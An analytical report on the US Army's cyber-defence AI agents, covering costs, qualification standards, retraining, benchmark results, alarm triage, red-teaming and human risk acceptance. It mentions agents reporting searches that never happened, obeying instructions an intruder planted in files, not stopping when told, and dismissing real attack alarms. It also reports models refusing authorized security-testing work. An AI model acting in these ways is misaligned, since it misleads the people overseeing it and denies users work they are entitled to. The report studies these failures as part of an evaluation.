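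Tokens for the expensive model would cost $264,000 a year, about as much as one or two skilled analysts. Checking the results could easily cost more. If a person spent 15 minutes on each of the 340 daily reports, the command would need about 11 people working full-time every day. On these assumptions, token prices are a weak reason to avoid frontier models at the present scale. They become a much stronger reason if the command expects to run many more agents or to run long investigations routinely.

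The Army's shortage in June does not show that tokens are unaffordable either. Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens* cites a Wired report that the Army's yearly subscription to Ask Sage, a service that gives staff access to many models, included 100 million tokens. One of AISI's long test runs could use that many, at a cost of $85. Ask Sage may charge much more per token, but the Army seems to have bought far too few tokens for the use it was encouraging. That supports Eubank's point about governance more than his point about price.

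### Why computing power stays scarce

Eubank also said "we're never going to have" enough computing power. The published account of his remarks doesn't give his reasons, but growing military demand makes the claim plausible. The Pentagon's general AI platform grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in six months, and staff built more than 100,000 agents on it in under five weeks, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. In May, Stanley called computing "a bottleneck" and said the department needed more of it at every level of classification. Spare computers on an unclassified network can't simply take over secret work. The Pentagon has asked for nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026).

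Cyber defense could use almost any amount of computing. If agents briefly investigated just one in a thousand of the 798 million incidents reported on the DODIN's backbone each day, they would use about 2 trillion tokens a day, roughly 100 times the department's reported wartime use. This would cost about $620 million a year at the price of Opus 4.6. Most of the incidents need no investigation, but defenders can't always tell in advance which ones do. Computing remains a limit even as prices fall, because lower prices make more incidents worth investigating.

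Running models in-house means buying a fixed number of computers instead of paying for each token. Extra work then costs little until the computers reach capacity, when investigations have to wait. The agents in the example would process about 10,000 tokens per second if their work were spread evenly over the day. If an attack forced them to do a day's work in one hour, they would need 24 times as much capacity. The command could buy enough computers for such an emergency and leave most of them idle on normal days, or buy fewer and decide which investigations go first. A commercial provider can share spare capacity among many customers, but it can do less of this on a classified network.

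The strongest open-weight models also need a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips for running it. It also reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A protection team that carries its own servers to a remote base would probably have to accept a similar drop, or connect to a larger data center over a link that an attacker might cut.

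## How an agent is trained and qualified for a job

After the task force combines a model and a harness into an agent, someone has to decide whether the agent can do a job. Eubank's approach is to treat it like a new member of staff and put it through the qualification process the military already uses for people.

### How a person becomes a host analyst

The process starts from DoD CIO's *Cyber Workforce Framework*, which divides military cyber work into seven areas and 74 work roles, each with a definition and a list of typical tasks, knowledge, skills and abilities. The host analyst's entry, DoD Cyber Exchange's *Host Analyst*, has eight core items and 100 additional ones. The core items are all knowledge, such as the principles of networking, cyber law and the types of cloud service. The additional items include the practical work, such as capturing a computer's memory for later study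 and checking whether an intrusion alarm is real.

A person then qualifies in two stages under DoD's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023). Within nine months of starting the job, a service member or civilian employee has to show the necessary knowledge, usually through a degree, an approved course or a professional certificate. Within 12 months, they also have to qualify on the job, which covers all the relevant content of the role and normally includes a documented period of supervised work. Examiners may use simulated networks. Anyone who misses a deadline without a waiver has to stop doing the job.

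The Army documents the practical stage in a job qualification record. A vacancy notice on USAJOBS, the federal government's hiring site, requires host analysts in the Cyber Protection Brigade to complete US Cyber Command's training courses, then obtain and keep "Army Job Qualification Record (JQR) Validation and Certification".

The department's manual leaves the details of supervision to each service. *U.S. Army Soldiers with the 172nd Cyber Protection Team Complete First Cyber* (Brooks, 2025) gives one public example of who signs, from a Michigan National Guard team. Facilitators from the National Guard Bureau oversaw hands-on assessments, then signed to certify that soldiers had completed the training. No published account names the person who signs for the Army's full-time teams.

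A warrant officer on the Michigan team said soldiers spend seven to eight months in school before they take this test. If the on-the-job stage then lasts the full year, a soldier needs up to 20 months to qualify, though many need less. Since October 2024, US Cyber Command has accepted the Army's school for enlisted cyber specialists in place of its own extra courses for host analysts, and in February 2025 it did the same for one Army warrant officer course, according to U.S. Army Cyber Command's *Agreements streamline work role qualifications for Army cyber warriors* (2025).

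### The agent's version

Eubank said at TechNet Augusta that each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, and that the task force trains it. The agent then goes on a mission "with a human watching" and delivers results. When it makes a mistake, people teach it how to do the task correctly and "it goes back in and retrains itself", AFCEA reported. Eubank also said the task force trained agents "to the same standard that humans get trained", according to DefenseScoop.

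TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* adds that an agent needs approval under its qualification record before it gets a mission. TechRadar took this from another outlet, and in AFCEA's quotation Eubank mentions the record but doesn't describe any approval. Whether approval comes before the mission matters because people do supervised work as part of qualifying. In October all the agents still worked with a human in the loop, so by the rules for people they look more like trainees than qualified analysts.

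Eubank may see them that way too. He said the command treats each agent "just like a human operator, so they are basic", according to DefenseScoop's October article. "Basic" is the lowest of the department's three proficiency levels, for someone who can handle routine, structured situations with frequent, specific guidance. Eubank may have meant that level, or only that the agents are simple. Ceder, reporting the same talk, wrote that the command trained agents to be "masters of their craft". "Master" is the top tier in the U.S. Army's *FACT SHEET* on extra pay for cyber soldiers, which would put the agents at the other end of the scale. "Basic" is the better guide because it is a direct quotation, while "masters" is Ceder's paraphrase.

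The human standard that applies to some of the agents is also unclear. The USAJOBS notice exempts data, AI and software engineering roles from the nine- and 12-month requirements. Two of the four roles Eubank named in August, developer and data engineer, seem to fall into those groups. The standard for the host analyst is much better defined.

The command has not published an agent's completed record, the pass mark, the number of tests or the name of an examiner. So "the same standard" could mean anything from a full set of practical tests to a list of tasks the team used as a guide while building the agent.

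### The 45-day claim

The figure of about 45 days for creating and training agents comes from DefenseScoop's paraphrase of Eubank, and it could refer to each agent or to the first group. If it refers to the first group, those agents were ready between mid-May and mid-June, since the command set up the team in April. The figure does not show that the agents had completed their qualification records by then.

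Forty-five days is much shorter than the 20 months that a soldier might need, but it doesn't include most of the agent's training. The language model's developer had already trained it on huge amounts of text, including manuals for operating systems and reports on malware. The task force only had to add the instructions, tools and practice for a particular job.

The team can copy a finished agent in minutes if there is enough computing power to run the copy, whereas a second soldier takes as long to train as the first. For a command that is short of people, this matters more than whether the first agent took 45 days or 90.

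### What "retrains itself" could mean

Suppose a host analyst agent reports an Army backup program as malware because the program copies thousands of files at night. A supervisor marks the report as wrong. That correction won't carry over to the agent's next run unless the model or the harness changes.

Engineers usually use "retraining" to mean changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. The team would collect corrected examples, often hundreds or thousands, and run software that adjusts the weights until the model gives the right answers more often. This can occupy specialized chips for hours or days. The team also needs a copy of the weights or a vendor that offers retraining as a service. The main danger is that improving one skill can damage another, because the same weights support many skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For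 example, an agent retrained on too many harmless backup programs might start to miss a real thief who copies files at night. Mixing old examples in with the new ones reduces the risk. Engineers can also train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, which makes the change easy to remove.

A much cheaper fix is to rewrite the agent's instructions. For example, someone can add a line telling the agent to check the list of authorized software before it reports a program as malware. This takes minutes and adds a few tokens to what the model reads each time. But instructions pile up over months of corrections. Some will contradict each other, and the model may overlook others.

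The agent could also rewrite its own instructions, which is perhaps the most literal reading of Eubank's phrase. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a case where a similar approach failed. A model kept notes for an agent and rewrote them as it worked through a series of tasks. By step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes. Agents did better when the model added and edited short, separate entries instead, scoring 10.6% higher than with strong alternatives. So agents can improve from feedback without any change to their weights, but the result depends heavily on how the harness stores the lessons.

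The harness could instead keep a library of corrected cases. When the agent encounters a program that copies files at night, the harness finds the old case and gives it to the model with the correction. This takes one search and some extra tokens, and a supervisor can delete a bad example at any time. However, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that agents tend to copy what they did in a stored case when a new one looks similar. A wrong answer in the library can therefore spread to later cases. Even a correct answer can mislead the agent, for example if an intruder's program resembles the backup software.

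Finally, the team could change the tools, for example by making the one that lists running programs also mark which are authorized. This takes skilled programming and testing, but it is the most dependable fix for this mistake because ordinary software then makes the comparison every time. The change could break another task that relied on the tool's old output.

An Army cyber unit separate from the task force wanted an AI system that soldiers could practice attacking on a training network. It used a small open-weight model that could run on ordinary processors. Such models often lost track of the conversation and did not reliably follow their instructions, 1st Lt. Tadeusz Sikorski wrote in The BYTE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After long tuning, a colleague solved the problem by limiting the model to two tools and adding a simple check before either could run. If the task force uses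 small models, it may have had the same problem.

The command has not said which of these methods it uses. A team of about ten people produced agents in 45 days, so it probably relied mostly on instructions, examples and tools, though open-weight models would also let it change the weights. The command probably doesn't let agents change themselves unsupervised. In October Eubank said people would remain essential to retraining the agents, according to MeriTalk.

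Each of these methods changes the agent that passed the test. An agent changed to recognize a backup program might lose the ability to read a login record, and the only way to find out is to repeat the tests after each change. A soldier who learns to recognize the program doesn't have to retake the whole test, because learning it doesn't take away the soldier's ability to read a login record.

### How many passes are enough

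Consider an invented checklist for the host analyst agent, based loosely on the official list of abilities. On a simulated network with a hidden intruder, the agent must:

- compare the programs on each computer with the authorized list;
- find any user accounts that should not exist;
- decide whether an intrusion alarm is real;
- locate the program that lets the intruder back in after a restart;
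- write a report with an accurate timeline.

The agent passes a trial if it gets all five right. A single pass is weak evidence of how often the agent will fail at work, because an agent that fails 30% of the time would still pass a single trial 70% of the time.

More trials narrow the range. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect score. For 20 passes in 20 trials, the bound is about 14%, because an agent that failed 14% of the time would have only a one-in-20 chance of passing all 20. For 100 passes in 100 trials, the bound is about 3%.

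The last column of the table applies these rates to the earlier example of 17 agentic mission elements that together carry out 340 investigations a day.

| Trials, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Failed investigations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 323 |
| 20 | 14% | 47 |
| 100 | 3% | 10 |
| 300 | 1% | 3 |

These are upper limits, and the real failure rates could be much lower. One failure in 20 trials raises the limit from 14% to about 22%.

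The same arithmetic applies to a soldier who takes the test once, but an examiner has other reasons to trust the soldier. The soldier has spent months in school and has probably done similar work in front of instructors. A person who can find malware on one laptop can usually find it on another, and the Army has long experience of how people who pass its tests perform afterward.

An agent that succeeds once is less likely than a human analyst to succeed again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can handle the same case differently each time. A small change in how a record is worded can also cause it to make a mistake. And if all 17 elements use copies of one agent, they all have its weaknesses, whereas 17 human analysts are unlikely to share exactly the same one.

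*τ-bench* (Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured this inconsistency by giving agents customer-service tasks and repeating each one several times. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts. Models have become far more capable since then, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. It measured reliability by whether an agent repeats its successes, handles small changes, fails predictably and avoids serious harm. The models tested are now several generations old and the tasks were not military, so the results are weak evidence of how often the Army's agents fail, but they show why a high average score is a poor substitute for repeated trials.

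The trials must also be independent. Twenty runs on the same simulated network mainly show that the agent can find one intruder in one hiding place. The team would need to vary the network, the intruder's methods and the harmless but misleading activity. It would also need to keep some scenarios secret from the people who correct the agent. If they fix each mistake and rerun the same 20 scenarios until the agent passes them all, a perfect score may only show that they fitted the agent to the test.

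Running a hundred short investigations as trials would cost about $210 in tokens, assuming 2.5 million tokens each and the mid-2026 price of Claude Opus 4.6. Grading them would take a person 25 hours, at 15 minutes each. Building 100 realistic scenarios would take much longer, but the team could reuse many of them for the next version. The task force could therefore test its agents far more thoroughly than the Army can test its soldiers. It may already do so, but Eubank has not mentioned repeated trials.

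### Whether human standards suit agents

Using the human standards means the task force does not have to define the job itself, because the Army has already worked out what a host analyst does. A commander who hears that an agent is a basic host analyst has a rough idea of what to give it and how closely to watch it. The standards also include a supervised period with written records, which is sensible for a new agent. The department's manual covers only personnel, so the command chose a stricter approach for software than it had to.

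The weakness of the standards is that they are designed for human candidates. The eight core items for a host analyst all cover knowledge, and a language model can recite facts about networking or cyber law without being able to investigate a computer. Professional certificates have the same problem. They are useful evidence about a person partly because people who have learned the material have usually also practiced using it. For an agent, only the practical stage provides much evidence that it can do the job.

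Even the practical items miss some of the ways agents fail. The official list has no item for reporting only searches that actually took place, because examiners rarely need to check whether a trained analyst imagined one. It also has none for ignoring instructions an intruder has hidden in a file, or for stopping when a supervisor says so. An agent could therefore pass every item on the list and still be unsafe to use. The task force may have added items for these failures to its agents' records, but it hasn't published any.

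Some Army cyber specialists doubt that checklists are enough even for people. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Cyber Education* (Szewczyk, 2025) describes a curriculum for host and network analysts that Capt. Szewczyk designed after serving in the Cyber Protection Brigade. He argues that mastering set tasks suits fields where the tasks and conditions stay the same, but in cyber defense they change, so analysts also need "adaptive expertise", the ability to solve complex problems in unfamiliar circumstances. The argument applies more strongly to agents, because the task force built them to mimic existing workflows and a skilled intruder will try to create a situation that the workflow doesn't cover.

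A human qualification also belongs to a person, who can take it to another post with the same role and level, whereas an agent's should apply only to one exact combination of model, instructions, stored examples and tools. If the team replaces the model, the agent may keep its name and role, but it should have to qualify again, because a newer model might do better overall and still fail a task that its predecessor handled well. Since capable new models now appear every few months, the command might have to requalify agents several times a year, which is another reason to build a large set of reusable tests.

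The command would also have to run trials with whole teams of agents. The military trains its human cyber teams in four phases, according to MeriTalk's *GAO report finds cyber mission force training gaps*: basic individual training, individual foundation courses, collective training, and sustainment training to keep skills up. The steps Eubank described cover only individual agents. But the task force has now mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, in which a network analyst agent might build its report on a host analyst agent's mistake, even if both had passed their own tests.

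## What the agents do, and how well

After passing its tests, an agent has to work on a network where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Threat hunting is probably the hardest of the jobs Eubank has described, because a hunter starts without an alarm and there may be no intruder to find.

### One hunt, step by step

The command has not published an account of a hunt by its agents, so this example is invented. Each step goes to the role that would normally do it on a human team.

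Intelligence reports warn that a foreign group has been stealing administrators' passwords and using them to move around military logistics networks. The group installs hardly any malware and relies on tools that administrators already use, a method called living off the land, so automatic alarms have little to detect. An agent in the analytic support role turns the warning into a hypothesis that can be checked against records: if the group is on this network, at least one administrator's account has probably logged in to computers that its owner doesn't manage.

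Nesburg, the Carnegie Mellon researcher, is studying whether agents can plan this early stage. Her system, Aegis-4, has four agents, according to Carnegie Mellon University. One describes the network and its surroundings, and another writes the questions that intelligence needs to answer. A third works out how an adversary's behavior would show up and which records would reveal it. The last checks that sensors are in the right places to collect those records.

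Next, a data engineer agent gathers login records, lists of programs that ran on each computer, and summaries of the traffic between computers. It converts the timestamps to one format and looks for gaps in the records.

The host analyst agent searches the logins and finds 40 cases in which an administrator's account reached an unfamiliar computer. The network analyst agent examines the traffic from those computers at the same times.

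Most of the 40 cases have innocent explanations. One administrator was covering for a colleague on leave, and another was moving a database. Logs rarely contain these explanations. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports a 14-month field study at a large university's security center, where analysts had to combine formal procedures with local knowledge of systems, users and recurring alarms. A visiting protection team can ask the local administrators, but an agent needs somebody to write that knowledge down or a way to ask for it.

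Suppose one account remains suspicious. The host analyst agent finds that the account copied files on three computers at two in the morning, and the network analyst agent finds large transfers to an outside address within the same few minutes. Because these records come from different sensors, the match is much stronger evidence than either record alone. The agents write a report with the evidence, the searches that found nothing, and the parts of the network for which they had no records. A person reads it and decides what to do about the account.

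The command's human analysts can do much of this work in Gabriel Nimbus, the Army's main data platform for defending networks, hunting, and monitoring what users do. It is unknown whether the agents use the platform. According to Garrett, the command has added two AI tools to it: NimbusAI, which manages the steps of an analysis, and GuardianGPT, which lets an analyst ask questions in ordinary English. Together they turn network data into briefings for commanders. Brown, who works on the platform, said NimbusAI "empowers one analyst to act as many" and lets a soldier start from a threat the software has already identified. Starting there saves time, but the analyst may then never look for an intruder the software missed.

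### Where the agents hunt

In August, DefenseScoop reported that the command's mission elements "scour the DODIN every day". Eubank gave a more cautious account in October, describing sandbox work and gradual entry to the Army's part of the network.

Both accounts could be accurate. The first agents may have reached the real network by August, while those the task force built later for a full protection team were still in the sandbox in October. Or the cyber protection elements may be ordinary human ones that do most of the daily searching, which would fit AFCEA's separate listing of them. Either way, the number 17 does not show how many agentic groups were searching a live network on a given day.

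Introducing agents gradually seems wise. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute write that the technical robustness needed to use such agents responsibly is still underdeveloped, as is the trust between people and agents.

The agent roles that Eubank has mentioned mostly cover the work of a human Cyber Protection Team's mission elements, not its headquarters section or support element. No report mentions an agent that leads the team or persuades local administrators to change something on their network. People will probably keep those jobs. A "team of agents" would then be a few soldiers, with agents doing most of the analysis.

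The task force has also started sharing its tools with the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command. A tool that searches login records should be fairly easy to reuse. A finished agent would be harder to reuse, because its instructions and stored examples reflect what is normal on the Army's network, and the DODIN contains thousands of other networks. The sharing could still be a useful test, since the other command didn't build the tools and has less reason to overlook their faults. That command hasn't published its experience with the tools.

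### Hunting with and without a question

Agents have done very badly in the published test that most resembles an open-ended hunt. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), five models searched databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records for traces of real attack techniques. They had to mark the exact time of each malicious event, with no guiding questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly marked an average of 3.8% of the malicious events.

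To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events in every category of attacker behavior. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models reached it in none. Opus 4.6's average could still be so low if most events were in the categories where it did badly. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a larger round with 11 models and more than 880 runs, which no model passed either. Each agent in that round received a briefing on the threat and could make up to 50 searches.

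An agent would do better in a real hunt than the 3.8% figure suggests. One intruder can leave many malicious events, and a hunter who finds only a few of them can still alert the team. So an agent that marks 3.8% of events may detect far more than 3.8% of intruders. Fifty searches is also a tight limit for so many records. Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells a security platform, so it has some interest in showing that models are not enough by themselves. Opus 4.6 is also an old model by December 2026. Even so, the result is far below what a commander would want from an agent hunting alone.

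Agents do much better when somebody gives them specific questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company, using a public set of security logs from the software company Splunk. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points at a cost of about 31 cents per attempt, compared with the roughly $2 assumed for a short investigation in the earlier cost example.

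The questions made the job considerably easier. For 23 of the 31, the agent also received information from earlier questions in the case, and it got a hint after each wrong answer, with some points deducted. The logs had been public since 2017, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. When Kassianik and colleagues took away the logs and all other tools, Opus 4.8 still earned 50% of the points using the questions alone.

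Memory can't explain all the good results, though. Claude Fable 5 earned only 14.6% from the questions alone, and 19.9% when it also had the earlier answers. With access to the logs and tools, it earned 88.4%, so most of its score seems to come from investigation.

Agents scored lower on an older test of guided work, *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), which asked them questions about attacks recorded in 57 tables of Microsoft security logs. The best model scored 0.606. The tests use different data and scoring, so the gap between that score and 93.9% doesn't measure a year's progress.

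The same caution applies to comparing 3.8% with 93.9%, but the gap is so large that the difference in the task probably explains much of it. If so, Task Force Lexington's agents should be far more useful for following up a specific suspicion than for searching a network without one. People might then help most by choosing a good question at the start of a hunt.

The guided test is also relevant to the command's decision to avoid frontier models. Extra searching did not make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 4,450 tool calls, compared with 603 for Opus 4.8, but earned only 73.0% of the points. Doubling DeepSeek's budget raised its score by only 0.9 percentage points. The best open-weight model tested, Kimi K3, came much closer with 87.1%, but it is Chinese, and the test included no American open-weight models.

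### Sorting alarms

Much defensive work begins with an alarm, which an analyst must either close or pass to a specialist. Passing on too many harmless alarms wastes specialists' time, but closing a real one can be worse, because it may never be looked at again.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents make this decision. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity through a working monitoring system and sampled 1,247 alarms, 225 of them from an attack. The agents could look up related alarms, follow an account or address through the records, and search for unusual patterns. All of them used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so they differed mainly in how the harness organized the work.

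The team tried five common designs, and each one missed at least 40.4% of the attack alarms. The agents often missed them because they treated an empty search as proof that there was no attack. One design chose each step after reading the previous result, as in the cycle described earlier. It dismissed 98.6% of the real attack alarms when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something.

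Asking an agent to review its own answer made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The agent often reinterpreted the same evidence instead of looking for more.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work differently. One agent plans the investigation and gives a verdict, while another runs its searches. A third agent challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a judge either decides or asks for more evidence. Closing an alarm requires stronger evidence than passing it to a person. This arrangement missed 3.1% of the attack alarms and passed 18.4% of all alarms to people, or about 229, of which about 218 were real.

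This result supports Eubank's view that a small team can do good work without the most capable models. GPT-4.1 was already old, and Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, did about as well in the new arrangement. For sorting alarms, a well-designed harness may matter more than a better model, though the opposite seems true for the Splunk investigations.

However, the researchers designed the new arrangement after studying what went wrong on the same 1,247 alarms, so it could do worse on others. The attack was also conspicuous, since 220 of its 225 alarms came from two kinds of scanning against web servers. Only two came from an intruder gaining greater control of a computer. An agent that recognizes scanning may still miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

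*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports similar success in detecting attacks but many more false alarms. Its agent recognized 97.1% of 475 real incidents and rejected 73.4% of 319 false alarms. According to the paper, experienced analysts typically recognize 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms. Those ranges come from general data on security centers, not from people who took the same test, so they don't show that the agent did better than human analysts would.

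*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) compared analysts who sorted suspicious emails reported by users, with and without an agent. Those with the agent were 550% more efficient. They remained careful with emails the agent labeled malicious, but they accepted its "harmless" labels much more readily than analysts without it judged emails harmless on their own. The result suggests that agents can save a lot of time on routine sorting, but it is little evidence of how they would perform in a hunt across thousands of computers, because each email is a small, self-contained case.

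### Panoptic Junction and the problem of false alarms

The Army has published a detection rate for Panoptic Junction, one of its AI systems, which is separate from Task Force Lexington. DefenseScoop reported that Booz Allen Hamilton, a defense contractor, is responsible for building the system and that its prototype used off-the-shelf AI.

Panoptic Junction uses the records the military keeps when it approves a computer system for use, along with intelligence about current threats, to identify which risks matter most for that system. A second set of AI functions then searches the event logs for signs of those risks. As a prototype, it detected 87% of malicious activity, according to the U.S. Army. In October 2026, Pugh put its success rate at roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA. In August, it could identify threats but not act on them, and Pugh wanted it to be able to do so, AFCEA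 reported.

Barrett, Eubank's predecessor, said the prototype had missed only failed attacks and behavior that "could be categorized as benign", according to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*. If she was right, the misses did little harm, although it is easier to call an event benign after the system has missed it, and detecting a failed attack can still help defenders prepare for the next one.

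None of these accounts reports how often Panoptic Junction flags harmless activity, although one aim of its pilot was to reduce false alarms. Without that number, the detection rate is weak evidence of how useful the system is.

Suppose a network produces 10 million events in a day, of which 100 are malicious. A system catches 90% of the malicious events and flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. These numbers are invented, but any network where attacks are rare has the same problem.

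| Malicious events caught | Harmless events flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% catches nine more malicious events but hardly changes the analysts' workload. Cutting the share of harmless events that the system flags from 0.1% to 0.01% removes about 9,000 false alarms. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all would be a day's work for about 315 people with the system in the top row and about six with the one in the bottom row.

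An agent that sorts alarms could do much of this checking. If it performed as well as the one in *SIR-Bench*, it would pass on about 87 of the 90 true alarms and 2,660 false ones, which would take 86 people to check. If it matched the redesigned system of Tsegai and colleagues, it would pass on about 87 true alarms but only 110 false ones, which six people could check. Neither test used alarms like these, so the number of people needed could be very different.

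Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system whose alarms go to analysts who recognize 90% of real attacks. When the analysts have time to review every alarm instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks the system detects also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts sometimes dismiss a real one. These figures are calculated from assumed accuracy rather than measured by observing analysts at work.

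### The agentic red team

The command's red team was using AI before the task force existed. Its earlier advisory tool, GHOSTCREW, let junior members draw on the experience of senior ones, according to the U.S. Army. Eubank has not said whether the agentic red team grew out of GHOSTCREW, what its agents have attacked, or whether they have found weaknesses that people missed.

The Army also plans automated "purple teaming", which combines the work of attackers and defenders to test its security. Pugh said in August that agents would assess the Army's network and its vendors. As of October, he had not given a date for the solicitation.

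Agents have a better record in authorized attacks than in open-ended hunting. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Kolter and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The network was in normal use, which makes the test more realistic than most. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall. It found nine genuine weaknesses, and 82% of its reports were valid.

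Lin et al. (2026), the conference version of the same paper, reports that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Agents were good at checking many computers systematically and at working on several weaknesses at once. They raised more false alarms than people did and struggled with programs with graphical interfaces. Existing agents did worse than most human participants, which again suggests that the harness matters a great deal.

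A red team can often deal with false alarms more easily than a defender can. If an agent reports a weakness, someone can try the attack in a safe environment to see whether it works. A defender who wants to dismiss a suspicious login may have to establish what a person was doing three weeks ago. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that automatic confirmation was necessary to control false alarms. It tested eight models, partly on five practice applications, where agents covered more than half of the weaknesses when they followed a set method but few when they did not.

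Refusals are a more awkward problem for a military red team. Kassianik and colleagues tested models on 39 hacking challenges, and GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of them at $1.16 per success. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 and solved 9.4% of the challenges. It solved 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, but other things may have changed between the runs, so verification may not explain the whole improvement.

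The Army could presumably arrange this kind of special access. Without it, a red team might get more done with a less capable model that doesn't refuse its requests. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, refused nothing and solved 86.4%. Refusals seem a stronger reason to avoid some commercial models than the price of tokens, although Eubank has not cited them.

### Staff work and the two-day claim

Agents also do paperwork. Eubank gave the example of the situation report, a regular summary of what a unit knows and is doing. TechRadar also lists cybersecurity risk management as a use but gives no details.

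The evidence on the command's earlier staff tools is thin. Maj. Lindsay Roman, the command's head of public affairs, called the document reviewer QUESCRIBE "a game-changer" in an Army article she wrote. She also reported that the teams learned about infrastructure and performance from "early setbacks" in the staff and coding projects. MeriTalk reports a more concrete result from Hetrick's team at the Pentagon, which built an agent for the White House's World Cup task force that cut the time for a short report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

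Drafting reports is a sensible early use, since the officer who signs a report usually knows enough to notice a mistake. The task is also frequent, so small savings add up. An error that the officer misses could still mislead a commander, but that risk is easier to manage than the risk of an agent wrongly declaring a network clean.

According to Ceder, Eubank said an AI agent could do in two days what took an analytic support officer six months. Ceder doesn't identify the task or say whether the agent's work was as good. Ceder also doesn't say whether the officer worked on the task full-time, whether the officer and the agent used the same data, or how long people spent checking the agent's results.

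These omissions can greatly change the result. Measured in calendar time, going from six months to two days is a 90-fold improvement. Measured in working hours, the agent is about 22 times as fast, because an officer who works 40 hours a week puts in about 1,040 hours in six months, while an agent can run for 48 hours in two days. If the officer spent only a quarter of that time on this task, the agent is about five times as fast.

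Checking the agent's work would reduce the gain further. Suppose the task takes the officer 1,040 hours, or 130 working days, and checking takes a tenth as long. That adds 13 working days to the agent's two, for a total of 15. The command would still get the result almost nine times as fast, somewhat more than the nearly sevenfold gain that Hetrick's team reported from its agent for the 101st Airborne.

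Eubank's claim is plausible for tasks that are mostly reading, such as searching a year of intelligence reports for mentions of one group. An agent can read far faster than a person and can split the reading among many copies of itself. The claim is less plausible for work that depends on asking people questions or waiting for an intruder to act. The command could test it by giving an officer and an agent the same records, then having an experienced analyst grade both reports without knowing who wrote which.

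## Who decides what an agent may do alone

An agent that finds an intruder could also act against the intruder, if someone permits it. In August 2026, Eubank's rule was that people answer for all risk. According to AFCEA, he told the TechNet Augusta audience that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf".

### What accepting a risk means

Commanders often have to choose between two options that could both go badly. A commander who accepts a risk chooses one, knowing what might go wrong, and takes responsibility for the result.

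Suppose an agent reports that an intruder probably controls a server that handles orders for helicopter parts. Disconnecting the server stops the intruder from going further, but it also stops the orders. Leaving it connected lets the orders continue and lets defenders watch the intruder, but the intruder may steal data or reach other computers.

The decision depends on the chance *p* that the server is infected, the harm *H* an intruder would do if the server stayed connected, and the harm *C* that disconnecting it would do. If disconnecting the server would prevent all of the intruder's harm, it is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If disconnecting it would lose 6 hours of work and an intruder would cause the loss of 60, the commander should disconnect it when the chance of infection is above 10%. If the server also holds a clinic's records,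 so that disconnecting it is as bad as losing 48 hours of work, the chance has to be above 80%.

An agent can estimate *p* from the records it searches. But *C* and *H* depend on what the unit is doing that day, such as whether the helicopters are about to evacuate wounded soldiers, and network records rarely show this. So a commander may have good reason to keep the decision even if the agent is better than any analyst at recognizing infections.

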